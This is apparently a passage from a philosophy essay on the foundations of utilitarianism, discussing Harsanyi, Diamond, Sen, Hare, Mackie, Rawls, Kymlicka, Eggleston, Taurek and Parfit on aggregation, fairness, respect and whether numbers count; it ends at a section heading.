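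The argument can also support utilitarianism without any claim that a larger total is a better outcome. Eyal (2014), in *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism*, describes the view that people should maximise utility because they must honour a hypothetical contract to promote happiness impartially. Someone who holds this view could use Harsanyi's observer to find out what the contract contains, whereas a pure consequentialist would use it to find out which outcome is better.

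### Diamond's coin

In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi, the economist Peter Diamond challenged the application of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions to society. Suppose an official has one indivisible dose of a medicine that two people need equally. Getting it is worth 1 to either of them and going without is worth 0. The official can give it to person 1 or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

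| Option | Heads | Tails | Person 1's expected utility | Person 2's expected utility | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to person 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss the coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Harsanyi's formula with equal weights makes the two options equally good, yet tossing the coin seems fairer. An official who prefers the toss for this reason, but is indifferent about which person gets the medicine, violates the independence condition. The options differ only if the coin lands tails, and in that case the toss replaces one outcome with another that the official considers equally good. The Pareto condition doesn't rank the options, because person 1 does better without the toss and person 2 does better with it.

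Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this line of criticism from Diamond through a 1970 book by Sen to a response that Harsanyi published in 1975. Harsanyi asked in its title whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", and he thought they did not. In the 1977 article he argued that people who decide on behalf of society should be at least as rational as they are in their own affairs. However the coin lands, one person gets the medicine and the other doesn't, and it is hard to see how a mixture of two equally good results could be better than either of them. Another puzzle is practical. If the coin favours person 1, the official is back where they started, choosing between handing over the medicine and tossing a coin, so someone who always preferred the toss would never hand it over.

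Diamond's supporters can answer that the toss changes the official's situation, because person 2 has now had a fair chance. "Person 1 gets the medicine after a fair toss" and "person 1 gets it because the official decided so" are different outcomes, and the first is better. Preferring the toss then no longer violates independence, since the two options lead to different outcomes even when the coin lands heads. But unless having had a fair chance makes person 2's own life go better, the two outcomes contain the same utilities and differ in value because of how people came to have them, so the official must give up welfarism.

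I think this answer succeeds and limits what Harsanyi can derive from rationality. An official can be perfectly consistent and still care about fair chances. Consistency rules out preferring the coin toss only if utilities are all that matters in an outcome, which is a claim about the good. A pure consequentialist can therefore prefer the coin toss too, by counting fairness as part of what makes an outcome good. Someone else might appeal to equal respect instead, saying that the outcomes are equally good but the official owes person 2 an equal chance.

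### Does the theorem's "utility" measure well-being?

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Bentham and his followers wanted to add up happiness or well-being, whereas Harsanyi added up numbers that represent people's choices between lotteries. Sen saw no reason to assume that these numbers measure how well anyone's life goes.

Suppose that the figures for the three policies measure well-being on a scale that makes sense independently of risk, and that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the logarithm of their well-being. These people are cautious enough to be indifferent between about 4.5 units for certain and a coin toss between 2 and 10, which averages 6. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the original numbers, which gives 180 for P, 210 for Q and 64 for R. An official who meets all of Harsanyi's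 conditions, including equal weights, therefore has to choose Q, although P contains more well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links the correct attitude to inequality with the correct attitude to risk. If a gamble is exactly as good for a person as the average well-being it offers, the official should maximise total well-being. If it is correct to be cautious when gambling with well-being, the official should hold the priority view, on which a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is.

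John Weymark, an economist who surveyed the debate in 1991, also pointed out that we can represent the same preferences with other numbers. If we replace each utility with 2 raised to the power of that utility, for instance, the official's ranking of outcomes that are certain corresponds to a product of individual numbers instead of a sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote his conclusion that the shape of the function combining these numbers has no significance, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of representation.

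Harsanyi replied that choices under risk reveal how much people care about things. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, winning must matter to them roughly a thousand times as much as losing the $5, perhaps because they badly need the money for a deposit on a car. If someone risks their life to escape a government that denies them a university education, that is good evidence that education is very important to them. The inference is reasonable, but a person might also take a large risk because they don't much mind risk, and their choices between lotteries don't separate this from the strength of their desire.

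Sen and Harsanyi never settled the matter. Sen held that nobody is obliged to use von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers when talking about welfare, and Harsanyi dismissed the alternative as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that, before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any one precise quantity. Someone who says that one box is twice the size of another might mean twice the volume or twice the length of each side. Similarly, people could say that one life was better than another without having decided what it means for one improvement to be twice as large as another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern offered a way to decide this. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi did not confuse utility with well-being, because "well-being" did not already refer to a different quantity.

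This defence is a problem for utilitarians because it makes the sum correct partly by a choice of unit, and other units are available. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in one state of health are worth a year in a better one, and the answers need not agree with people's choices between lotteries. The official also cannot take the gains and losses between P and Q as given, because their size depends on the unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think that, after Harsanyi, the main question is what to add up, not whether to add. That seems right for anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions.

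### Later results

Fleurbaey and Mongin tried to answer Sen's objection on his own terms. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being, measured independently of risk. Their crucial assumption is that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. By the aggregation theorem, the extended ranking must also be a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Given enough variety in the outcomes, the two sums can rank them all the same way only if each person's utility is a linear function of their well-being, so that equal increases in well-being always bring equal increases in utility. Any other official who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge as a weakness from a utilitarian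 point of view.

The cautious people in the logarithm example don't satisfy the crucial assumption, because no official can rank certain outcomes by their total well-being, defer to their unanimous preferences about gambles and also meet the conditions on rational preference. A utilitarian who thinks that caution about one's own well-being is reasonable therefore has to reject some part of the assumption, though Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that any utilitarian would. The claim that Broome called "Bernoulli's hypothesis" would rule out such caution. On this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as great, so staking everything on a fair coin, to double one's well-being or lose it all, is exactly as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome finds this implication implausible at first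 sight.

The economist Marcus Fleming proved a theorem in 1952, which Harsanyi also adopted, that derives a sum without considering risk. Its main condition is separability, which means that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which of them is better doesn't depend on how everyone else is doing. With at least three people and some technical assumptions, the value of an outcome is again a sum of one number for each person. Egalitarians have a reason to reject separability, since they may think the importance of raising someone from 4 to 5 depends on whether others have 5 or 50. The theorem also doesn't favour total well-being over the priority view, because a sum of the logarithms of people's well-being satisfies separability too.

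### Hare's universal prescriptions

Hare argued without lotteries. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted alongside Harsanyi's, he claimed to rely "entirely on the formal properties of the moral concepts". He thought moral judgements have two such properties. They are prescriptive, meaning that someone who sincerely makes one is telling people what to do. They are also universalisable, meaning that someone who makes one about a situation must make the same judgement about every situation exactly like it, whoever is in it.

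His derivation of utilitarianism goes roughly as follows:

1. An official who judges that they ought to choose P prescribes P for all exactly similar situations, including imaginary ones in which the official is the first, second or third person.
2. To do this rationally, the official must imagine being each person with that person's desires, as these would be if the person were well informed and thinking clearly.
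3. The official's own desires and ideals count only if the official is one of the people affected, and then no more than anyone else's.
4. All that remains to guide the decision is what the people affected want. Since the official might be any of them, equal desires receive equal weight.
5. The official therefore chooses whatever satisfies their desires most overall.

Hare was cautious about the last step, writing only that equal weight "seems to mean" promoting the greatest total. Eggleston shows what is missing with the example of a city considering widening a road. Each nearby resident would lose more than any commuter would gain, but there may be many more commuters. One way to take everyone's interests equally seriously is to side with whoever has most at stake. Eggleston's utilitarian needs a separate premise, that different people's gains and losses can be added together, to let many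 small gains outweigh a few larger losses.

Hare borrows an idea from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis that makes this premise easy to overlook. The official imagines living through everyone's situation, one after another in random order, so that all the gains and losses fall to a single person, who can weigh them against each other. This is Sidgwick's assumption in another form. Even a person who had to live all three lives might accept a smaller total to avoid one terrible life.

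Hare's theory attaches no value to equality as such. He nevertheless expected utilitarians to favour fairly equal distributions in practice, because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one and because inequality breeds envy and hatred. He also accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh the suffering involved, the theory would require satisfying it. He replied that no actual Nazi had such a desire, and that our moral convictions developed for cases people are likely to meet. He wanted people to live by firm everyday principles, and to use utilitarian calculation only for choosing those principles and for reflecting at leisure. His account explains why a utilitarian might share our horror at the Nazi example. It doesn't show that the horror is mistaken, unless we already trust the theory more than our convictions about unusual cases.

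### Mackie's reply

J. L. Mackie, who taught a seminar with Hare at Oxford, criticised the derivation in an essay for *Utility and Rights* (1984), edited by Frey. Mackie wanted to defend the popular idea that everyone should have a "fair go". Hare's method gives everyone's desires equal weight, but it may then require sacrificing one person's well-being without limit for the benefit of others. Mackie argued that a person can receive equal consideration in this sense and still have much less than a fair go.

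Mackie compared two people, A and B, who are equally needy. If B gets more out of the same resources, taking some from A and giving them to B increases the total satisfaction of needs. A utilitarian about needs must approve of the transfer, but someone who thinks each person has an equal claim to have their needs met will object, because it leaves A worse off than B. Mackie preferred the equal-claim view, and thought utilitarians in effect treat everybody's labour, talents and even bodies as common property.

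The two philosophers also disagreed about how much follows from the meaning of "ought". Suppose an official refuses to choose P because they believe that nobody should fall below 5 so that better-off people can gain. The official can prescribe this for every similar situation, including those in which they would be the first person and lose 3 units by it. The judgement is universal and makes no exception in the official's favour. Hare excludes it only by requiring the official to treat the belief as just one desire among many. But how much a moral belief should count against other people's desires is itself a moral question, which suggests that Hare has presented a moral standard as a matter of logic.

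Hare denied this. As Frey notes, he regarded even a right to equal concern and respect as purely formal, which would mean that anyone who uses moral language correctly is already committed to it. Russell's objection to Moore is relevant here, because Mackie knew how to use the word "ought" and could still ask whether he ought to satisfy the most desire overall. As with Moore, the objection isn't conclusive, but Hare needs more than the ordinary meaning of "ought" to rule out Mackie's answer. Mackie didn't claim this formal status for his own theory. He began by assigning everyone a right to a fair go, and held that the only absolute right is to equal respect in the procedures that settle conflicts between other rights.

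## Rawls, Kymlicka and the two justifications of utilitarianism (1971–2019)

Harsanyi and Hare both relied on an assumption of impartiality, which suggests that utilitarians start from the equality of persons. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls instead thought that utilitarians start from the good and define the right as producing as much of it as possible, and he blamed this structure for utilitarianism's unfair results. Kymlicka replies in *Filosofía política y contemporánea*, the Spanish edition of his political philosophy textbook, that utilitarians can start from either place. Both starting points lead to the same test for acts, at least when the number of people is fixed, but they face different objections.

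### Rawls's definition of a teleological theory

Rawls called a theory *teleological* if it defines the good independently of the right and then defines the right as whatever maximises the good. According to *Deontological vs. teleological theories* (Reidy, 2014), Rawls took this definition from William Frankena. He called every other theory *deontological*, because either its account of the good already includes moral requirements or it doesn't define the right as maximising the good. This differs from the common use of the word for rules that hold whatever the consequences. Rawls thought that "all ethical doctrines worth our attention take consequences into account".

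Seleme (2004), in *¿Puede el utilitarismo ser deontológico?*, gives the example of a theory that treats artistic achievement as good in itself. The theory is teleological if the right social arrangement is the one that produces the most art, and deontological if it is the one in which every person achieves something artistic, as far as they are able. Both versions have the same account of the good, but the second includes concern for individuals in the rule linking the good to the right.

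Rawls's own theory is deontological on both counts. It gives priority to equal basic liberties for all citizens, then requires the largest possible share of primary goods for the worst-off. Primary goods are things people need whatever they want to do with their lives, such as income and opportunities. Seleme explains that Rawls based his list of these goods on an idea of how free and equal citizens should regard one another, so moral assumptions shape his account of the good.

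The definition has some odd results. The official who chooses R (4, 4 and 4) does so because they think equality makes it the best of the three outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* counts such views as consequentialist, because acts are still right only insofar as they maximise whatever makes states of affairs good. Rawls denied that such views are teleological in the classical sense, because he thought that questions about distribution belong to the right. Seleme points out that someone who says an act is right if it produces *enough* good counts as deontological because they are not maximising, even if respect for persons plays no part in their reasoning. A pure consequentialist could hold either view, so Rawls's criticism of teleological theories applies to only some pure consequentialists, including classical utilitarians.

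### The separateness of persons

Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarians is that they ignore the separateness of persons. A student who gives up an evening to prepare for an exam accepts a loss for the sake of a larger gain, and this makes sense because the same person gets both. Rawls thought utilitarians extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society, as though its members' lives were parts of a single life. *Utilitarianism and Public Justification* puts the separateness thesis in terms of people's projects. People have aspirations of their own that deserve respect, so we can't compensate one person for a sacrifice simply by giving something to others.

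Suppose P and Q described three years of one life. Someone who chose P would have a bad year with 2 units of well-being, but would also enjoy the years with 10 and 9. When the numbers belong to three people, the third person has only 2 units.

The complaint fits Sidgwick and Hare well, since both treated the lives of different people like parts of one life. It fits Harsanyi's aggregation theorem less well, because the theorem starts from separate people with separate preferences.

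The separateness of persons also doesn't tell the official what to choose. In a move from P to Q, the first and second persons lose 3 units each, and the third person's gain doesn't compensate them either. Under every option, somebody has less than they could have had, so a ban on uncompensated losses would forbid all three. The official needs a further principle about which losses people can fairly be asked to bear. Rawls defended maximin for this purpose. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds his argument for it unconvincing, but credits him with showing that the plain sum is "merely one possible function among many" that morality might require us to maximise. This seems fair, since anyone who adds up well-being across persons needs to justify doing so, as does anyone who prefers another formula.

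### Two arguments for maximising utility

Kymlicka separates two ways of arguing that right acts maximise utility. The *equal-consideration argument* runs:

1. People matter, and they matter equally.
2. Each person's interests should therefore have equal weight.
3. Right acts will therefore maximise utility.

The *teleological argument* runs:

1. The basic duty is to bring about valuable states of affairs.
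2. A state of affairs is more valuable the more utility it contains.
3. Right acts therefore maximise utility.

Both arguments require counting everyone's utility equally, but for different reasons. In the teleological argument, equal counting is only a means of finding the largest total, whereas in the equal-consideration argument it is the goal. Maximising is then only a "by-product" of a procedure "intended to aggregate people's preferences fairly", as Kymlicka writes in his 1988 article *Rawls on Teleology and Deontology*, quoted by Eyal. The equal-consideration argument makes utilitarianism a form of impure consequentialism, while the teleological argument makes it a pure form.

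Kymlicka thinks that most modern utilitarians, including Harsanyi and Hare, rely on equal consideration, and he names Moore's *Ethics* as a rare purely teleological work. Mill is harder to place. He found the spirit of utilitarianism in the golden rule, which sounds like equal consideration, but he told Spencer he assumed only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar distinction in 1981. He observed that some utilitarians offer their theory as the best way of treating people as equals, while others think that more welfare is good in itself. As Seleme describes, Dworkin had already sorted political theories in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) by whether their most basic premise is a goal (such as the general welfare), a right (such as everyone's right to the greatest possible liberty) or a duty (such as obedience to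 the Ten Commandments). Kymlicka adds that utilitarians can begin with a goal or with a right and reach the same formula.

He also argues that Rawls's complaint about separateness depends on mixing the two arguments, since neither contains the step from one person's life to a whole society. That is true of the arguments as he states them, but the equal-consideration argument needs a further step to get from giving interests equal weight to maximising their sum. Sidgwick and Hare made that step by treating many lives as one.

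### A test with population

The arguments lead to the same conclusions about P, Q and R, and would do so for any choice that affects a fixed group of people. They can lead to different conclusions when the choice determines how many people there will be. Suppose ten people each have 10 units of well-being, and their government could encourage births until there were twenty people with 5.5 units each.

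| Population | Well-being of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 10 | 100 |
| 20 people | 5.5 | 110 |

On the teleological argument, the larger population is better by 10 units and the government has a duty to bring it about. Kymlicka takes this kind of case from Derek Parfit, who asked whether we ought to double the population even if that nearly halved everyone's well-being. Parfit thought that utilitarianism naturally leads to the conclusion that we ought to, and that we should reject this conclusion.

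The equal-consideration argument leads to the opposite conclusion. The ten existing people would lose 4.5 units each. The other ten will never exist if the government does nothing, so they have no interests to set against this loss. Kymlicka cites Broome's remark that we can't owe it to anyone to bring them into existence, because if we don't, there is nobody we have failed.

The example shows that the two arguments are more than two descriptions of one theory, but we can't tell from it which argument somebody accepts. A teleological utilitarian who ranks outcomes by average well-being would prefer ten people at 10 to twenty at 5.5 without considering anybody's claims.

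Equal consideration also has trouble with choices about which people will exist. Suppose ten new people will exist whatever the government does, but its policy determines whether they are ten people with 5 units of well-being each or ten *other* people with 8. If the government chooses the first policy, nobody can complain, because those ten would otherwise never have lived, and a life at 5 is worth having. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Most of us think the government should choose the group at 8. A teleological utilitarian can easily explain why, but someone who considers only the claims of particular people cannot.

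### Does either argument succeed alone?

Kymlicka asks to whom we would owe a duty to maximise utility. We can't owe it to states of affairs, which have no moral claims. If we owe it to the people who would benefit, because they matter as much as everyone else, the duty rests on equal consideration after all. He concludes that maximising for its own sake is better described as a non-moral ideal, rather like an aesthetic one.

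Kymlicka compares this view with that of Nietzsche, another of Rawls's examples of a teleological thinker. Nietzsche wanted to promote creativity, which only a few people can achieve, and everyone else is useful insofar as they help those few. Everyone can have some well-being, so a teleological utilitarian has to take account of everybody. But Kymlicka argues that people still count in this theory only as contributors to a total.

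This objection assumes that we owe every moral duty to somebody. Sidgwick and Moore did not accept this, and the non-identity problem gives others a reason to doubt it. If it is wrong for the government to bring about the ten lives at 5 when ten lives at 8 were possible, the wrong has no victim, yet it is hard to believe that the mistake is only aesthetic. Kymlicka shows that the teleological argument doesn't express respect for persons, but he doesn't show that morality consists only of such respect.

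Kymlicka considers equal consideration a better foundation, but denies that it supports utilitarianism. In his example, the government of a mostly white country plans to build one hospital for every 100,000 people, whatever their race. Some white citizens want Black citizens to have less health care. If these preferences are numerous and strong enough, satisfying them may produce the most utility, and a utilitarian who counts every preference must then approve of doing so.

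Dworkin called such wishes *external preferences*, because they concern what other people should have, and he thought that a utilitarian who counts them contradicts himself. People with racist preferences believe that some citizens matter less than others. A utilitarian can't reject that belief as false and also work to satisfy preferences based on it. Kymlicka agrees, and concludes that the principle that requires us to count people equally also requires us to exclude these preferences. Utilitarians often answer that discrimination would reduce utility in the long run, for instance by making everyone afraid of losing their own rights. Kymlicka replies that this gives the wrong explanation, because discrimination wrongs its victims, whatever others come to fear.

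The hospital example is most damaging to utilitarians who identify well-being with getting what one wants. Someone with a different account of well-being might say that racists' lives go no better when other people lack hospitals. But Kymlicka also makes a more general point about cases where the sum seems unfair. He mentions Thomas Nagel, who proposed supplementing the duty to produce the best outcome with a requirement to treat people as equals. The proposal makes sense only if the duty to produce the best outcome has a justification that doesn't depend on treating people as equals. Someone who added up utilities *because* this seemed the way to treat people as equals has no reason to go on adding them once doing so turns out to treat people unequally.

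Kymlicka suspects that utilitarianism looks attractive because its defenders tacitly use both arguments, one from equal consideration for people and the other from maximising the good. When critics object that adding up everyone's good is an unfair way to treat people, the value of producing more good seems to give an extra reason to accept it. He calls this incoherent, because morality can't be fundamentally about both.

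That goes too far. Eggleston finds no incompatibility between the premises of the two arguments and thinks a person may accept both. People often have two good reasons for one conclusion. Accepting both becomes a problem where the arguments have different implications, as they do about population, because the utilitarian must then decide which has priority. Accepting both also does not answer Kymlicka's other objections, since two weak arguments do not make a strong one merely by sharing a conclusion.

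### Critics of the equal-consideration reading

Rawls's defenders denied that equal consideration provides a real alternative to the teleological form of utilitarianism. Samuel Freeman took this view in his 1994 article, *Utilitarianism, Deontology, and the Priority of Right*, and Seleme later argued for it in detail.

Seleme begins with an unstated premise of the equal-consideration argument, that a person's good consists in their well-being or utility. The right to equal consideration explains why everyone's good should count equally, but not why utility is what is good for them. Utilitarians decide that on other grounds, without reference to how people should treat each other, so they still define the good independently of the right, as Rawls said. If their standard also requires them to maximise this good, they meet both parts of his definition, even though they started from equal consideration.

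Seleme tests whether Kymlicka could put equal consideration into the standard of right action itself, using the example of a dictator who cares only about power and ignores everyone's preferences, but whose policy happens to maximise utility. On the teleological reading, the policy is right. If the standard also requires decision-makers to count everyone's preferences equally, the policy is wrong, because the dictator did not count them at all. A theory that condemns the policy is deontological in Rawls's sense, but Rawls would not call it utilitarian, because utility is no longer its final test of right action. Kymlicka's theory is therefore either still teleological or no longer utilitarian.

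This seems correct as a defence of Rawls's classification. Kymlicka holds that utilitarianism is a criterion for judging acts, not a method for making decisions, so he has little reason to condemn the dictator's policy for the thoughts behind it. He can accept that his utilitarians use a maximising standard and insist only that they have a moral reason for using it. Seleme replies that this explains why some people adopt the doctrine, but that their reasons are not part of it. But anyone who wants to know whether the right follows from the good alone has to examine those reasons, because two people can share a standard even if one derived it from the value of outcomes and the other from the equality of persons.

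Eyal objects instead that Kymlicka classifies theories inconsistently. To call Bentham, Harsanyi and Hare deontologists, Kymlicka has to classify theories by what *makes* acts right, and not just by which acts are right. On this approach, a consequentialist thinks that acts are right because they have the best consequences, so a utilitarian should be someone who thinks that acts are right because they maximise utility. But if Bentham and the others regard maximising as a by-product of equal consideration, they don't think this either, and so they are not utilitarians of any kind. Eyal is right that Kymlicka applies his test to "consequentialist" but not to "utilitarian". Applying it to both would change what we call these philosophers, but not their reasons or the disagreement about population.

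### The Consequentialist and the Respecter

Eggleston, who credits his division to Kymlicka, compares the two strategies by inventing a character for each. Both are act utilitarians. The Consequentialist argues from the three claims into which Sen divided utilitarianism: welfarism, sum-ranking and act consequentialism. He begins with the value of states of affairs, and individuals come in only because their well-being contributes to it. The Respecter begins with conflicts between individuals, and thinks that settling a conflict morally means settling it in the way that best treats them with respect. She has four principles:

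- *Respect and interests*: decision-makers treat someone respectfully if, and to the extent that, they aim to protect and promote that individual's interests.
- *The well-being conception of interests*: an individual's interests consist in their well-being.
- *Respect and additivity*: treating several individuals respectfully requires regarding each one's gain or loss as adding to, or subtracting from, the moral quality of the act.
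- *Respect and equality*: it also requires regarding them all as equally important, so that nobody's gains or losses get extra weight.

None of these refers to maximising. The Respecter chooses P (10, 9 and 2) over Q (7, 6 and 5) for its net gain of 3. Choosing the largest net gain from any starting point also produces the largest total, so she makes the same choice as the Consequentialist.

Hare's derivation lacked the premise of additivity. Without it, she could side with whoever has most at stake, but that rule can't decide between P and Q because each of the three people stands to gain or lose 3 units. Additivity lets her choose by counting two gains as outweighing one loss, although philosophers dispute whether the number of people on each side should count. Eggleston acknowledges that he gives her this principle because she could not be a utilitarian without it.

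Eggleston takes the Respecter's equality principle to rule out extra weight for disadvantaged people. But giving extra weight to the worst off is also impartial, so the Respecter needs an argument that equal importance means equal weight for every unit of well-being.

The population example shows another limit. When the population grows from ten to twenty, the existing ten lose 45 units between them while the total rises by 10, so the option with the largest net gain for them no longer has the largest total. If the Respecter considers only existing people, she will choose the smaller population and depart from act utilitarianism. To avoid this, she must say that the government disrespects possible people by not creating them, but if Broome is right, there is nobody for it to disrespect.

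### Are people receptacles for well-being?

A common objection to act utilitarians is that they treat people as mere receptacles for well-being. According to the objection, they care about an individual's well-being only because well-being is good, and the individual is just its location. Sen and Williams made a similar point by comparing persons to petrol tanks.

Eggleston thinks the objection applies to the Consequentialist. The Consequentialist can answer that this is a fairly good way to be treated, since it is better to be noticed by a maximiser of well-being as a possible recipient than to be passed over like a statue or a corpse. The answer has some force, but it doesn't deny that he helps people for the sake of a larger project. The Respecter can deny that she does this, because her first concern is with the individuals, and the largest total of well-being is only the result of how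 she settles their conflicts. She can say that she has no more of an agenda beyond those individuals than a Kantian or a believer in natural rights does.

Richard Yetter Chappell offered utilitarians another reply in a 2015 article that Eggleston discusses. Chappell distinguishes two views of what is valuable. On the *token-monistic* view, only total welfare is good in itself, and each person's welfare is a means to it. Chappell regards this view as perverse and agrees that the receptacles objection defeats it. On the *token-pluralistic* view, each person's welfare is a separate final good, valuable for its own sake and not as part of a total. A good person will then have a separate desire for each individual's welfare.

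The difference appears in cases of conflict. A driver who moves fuel from one tank to another, and picks up some extra on the way, has no reason to regret the emptier tank, but an official who chooses P over Q does have something to regret. Chappell holds that the larger benefit to the others may outweigh the third person's loss but "does not cancel it", and that the loss remains regrettable for that person's sake.

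Eggleston thinks the pluralistic view matches the Respecter's way of thinking and the monistic view matches the Consequentialist's. The pairs are similar but don't match exactly, because Chappell's pluralism is a claim about what is good, not about respect or what we owe to anyone. A pure consequentialist could adopt it, say that the best outcome is the one in which these separate goods weigh most overall, and maximise. He could then answer the receptacles objection without using any of the Respecter's premises.

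The answer also meets part of Rawls's complaint, because a utilitarian who accepts it doesn't imagine that the first two people's gains compensate the third. But the third person still ends up with 2, and might reasonably care more about having 5 than about whether the official feels regret. Chappell's pluralism shows that utilitarians can recognise the separateness of persons when they describe what is lost, but not that adding up gains and losses is the right way to decide who loses.

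### Abel, Beth and the meaning of respect

The Respecter also has a problem, which Eggleston calls the "bad account of respect" objection. He adapts an example from Nagel in which the parents of two siblings, Abel and Beth, are about to move. Abel loves soccer and might win a college scholarship if the family moves to the suburbs, where the best youth leagues are. Beth has unusual medical needs that only the research hospitals in the city can address. Treatment would help her only partly, so the city would benefit her less than the suburbs would benefit Abel.

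Suppose the suburbs would add 6 units to Abel's life and the city 4 to Beth's. Both characters must say the family should move to the suburbs. The Respecter must add that her principles explain what it is to treat the two children respectfully, so respect gives Abel the stronger claim. Many people would say that respect for Beth includes paying attention to how badly off she already is. Eggleston mentions other things that the Respecter's account omits. Suppose Bonita has cleaned and painted a spare room to make it her bedroom, and her brother Adam then asks for it because he spends more time at home. Respect seems to require their parents to consider more than how much each child would benefit.

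The Consequentialist avoids this objection because he has no theory of respect. He can say that moving to the suburbs is right without claiming that it is the respectful thing to do. This makes his argument easier to defend, but it doesn't make his conclusion more plausible. Anyone who believes that Beth has the stronger claim will still think he has given the parents the wrong advice, and he can't answer them by saying that his argument doesn't depend on respect.

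The philosopher Peter Railton doubts that the idea of respect can settle disputes of this sort. A deontologist may think that respecting people means not using them in certain ways, while a consequentialist may think it means giving everyone's good an equal claim and advancing it as much as possible. Each can describe acts the other permits as failures of respect. This is a problem for the Respecter, who needs her conception of respect to be convincing enough to justify utilitarianism, and equally for critics who hope to refute utilitarianism by appealing to respect alone.

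### Utilitarians who are not consequentialists

The Consequentialist can draw support from an analogy with prudence, since it seems rational for people to promote their own good as far as they can. The analogy doesn't help the Respecter, because act consequentialism is not one of her premises, but Eggleston argues that this also gives her some freedom. She can hold that right acts produce the best outcomes but deny that this is what makes them right. She can do without a theory of good outcomes. She can even hold that preserving the natural environment is good apart from anyone's well-being, while maintaining that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, whether or not its outcome is the best.

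Eyal gives an example of this last position. A judge must decide whether to punish an assassin who is now quadriplegic and whom the public believes to be innocent. Punishment would deter nobody, console nobody and make the assassin suffer. The judge thinks the world would still be better overall if the assassin got what they deserve. But the judge also believes that one should always maximise utility, perhaps as a matter of compassion, and so lets the assassin go.

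This judge is a utilitarian who knowingly brings about the worse of two outcomes. The position violates Vallentyne's condition that any alternative more valuable than a permissible act must itself be permissible, so it isn't consequentialist even in his broad sense. It may also seem strange to believe that deserved punishment improves the world but that this isn't a sufficient reason to punish. Eyal concedes the oddity and claims only that the view is consistent. If he is right, the utilitarian formula for right action doesn't have to come from an account of the good. We also can't infer from the fact that a person maximises well-being that they think a larger total makes the world better.

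## Does equal respect require equal shares? Equality, priority and numbers (1973–2014)

Eggleston's Respecter treats people as equally important by giving every unit of their well-being the same weight. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen had already argued that this can have results that hardly look like equal treatment. He complained that anyone who ranks outcomes by total well-being is "supremely unconcerned" with who gets what.

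Sen imagined two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility from any given income as the other. Suppose they have 100 units of income between them, and that the disabled person's utility is the square root of their income, while the other person's is twice the square root of theirs.

| Disabled person's income | Other person's income | Disabled person's well-being | Other person's well-being | Total well-being |
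|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

The first row has the largest total. Hare expected utilitarians to favour fairly equal distributions in practice, but here they would not. Because the disabled person gets less out of money, they receive less income on top of the disadvantage of the disability itself. Sen thought they should have the larger income, which happens only in the last row.

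A utilitarian can answer that a unit of well-being counts the same whoever has it. But giving two people equal incomes or equally good lives also treats them equally, and the premise that both matter equally doesn't determine which of these three kinds of equality to choose.

### One stranger or five

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, objects to adding up different people's losses at all. He imagines having a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think Taurek should save the five. He would toss a coin, because he thinks giving everyone a fifty-fifty chance best expresses his "equal concern and respect for each person". He would still toss it if there were fifty people instead of five.

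Taurek describes what he would do and doesn't quite say that everyone must do it, but many readers take the passage to imply a duty. Bradley thinks Taurek relies on the principle that a rescuer must give each person the greatest possible equal chance of survival.

Taurek responds to the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking for whom they are worse. If David is the one who dies, his death is worse for him. If the other five die, each death is worse for the person who dies, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. If Taurek could save either one or five of six equally valuable objects from a fire, he would save the five because together they are worth more to him. But people matter to him because of what their losses mean to them, and he sees no point of view from which these separate losses add up.

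Taurek also argues from ownership. If the drug belonged to David, David could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek infers that anyone else who had the drug could give it to David, so there can't be a general duty to save the five. The same reasoning commits him to saying that a bystander may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, and he accepts this.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that only David has this permission. People may give some priority to their own lives and limbs, but a bystander who saves a stranger's arm isn't protecting their own. On adding up suffering, Parfit points out that someone who has fifty headaches suffers more than someone who has one. He argues that "sum of suffering" means the same when the headaches belong to fifty people, and that the sum can be larger without anyone feeling all of it. He also denies that saving the five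 shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that there is some reason to give David a chance, but thinks the other lives outweigh it.

Parfit is right that the sum makes sense, but it may not give the rescuer a reason, and he leaves room for doubt in another case. Suppose we can spare one person a day of agony, or spare each of a great many people a day of minor pain. Someone may feel sure that we should help the one person, even if that person would not be the worst off over their whole life. A consequentialist who agrees has to say that the agony is the worse outcome however many people have the minor pain, which brings them closer to Taurek's view. Parfit suggests instead that the many pains may be worse and the one person's claim may still be more urgent. A consequentialist can't say this, because the right act would then have the worse outcome.

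Taurek and Parfit can each claim to treat the six people equally. Taurek gives each person an equal chance of being saved, while Parfit gives each life equal weight and then adds up the lives.

### Breaking the tie

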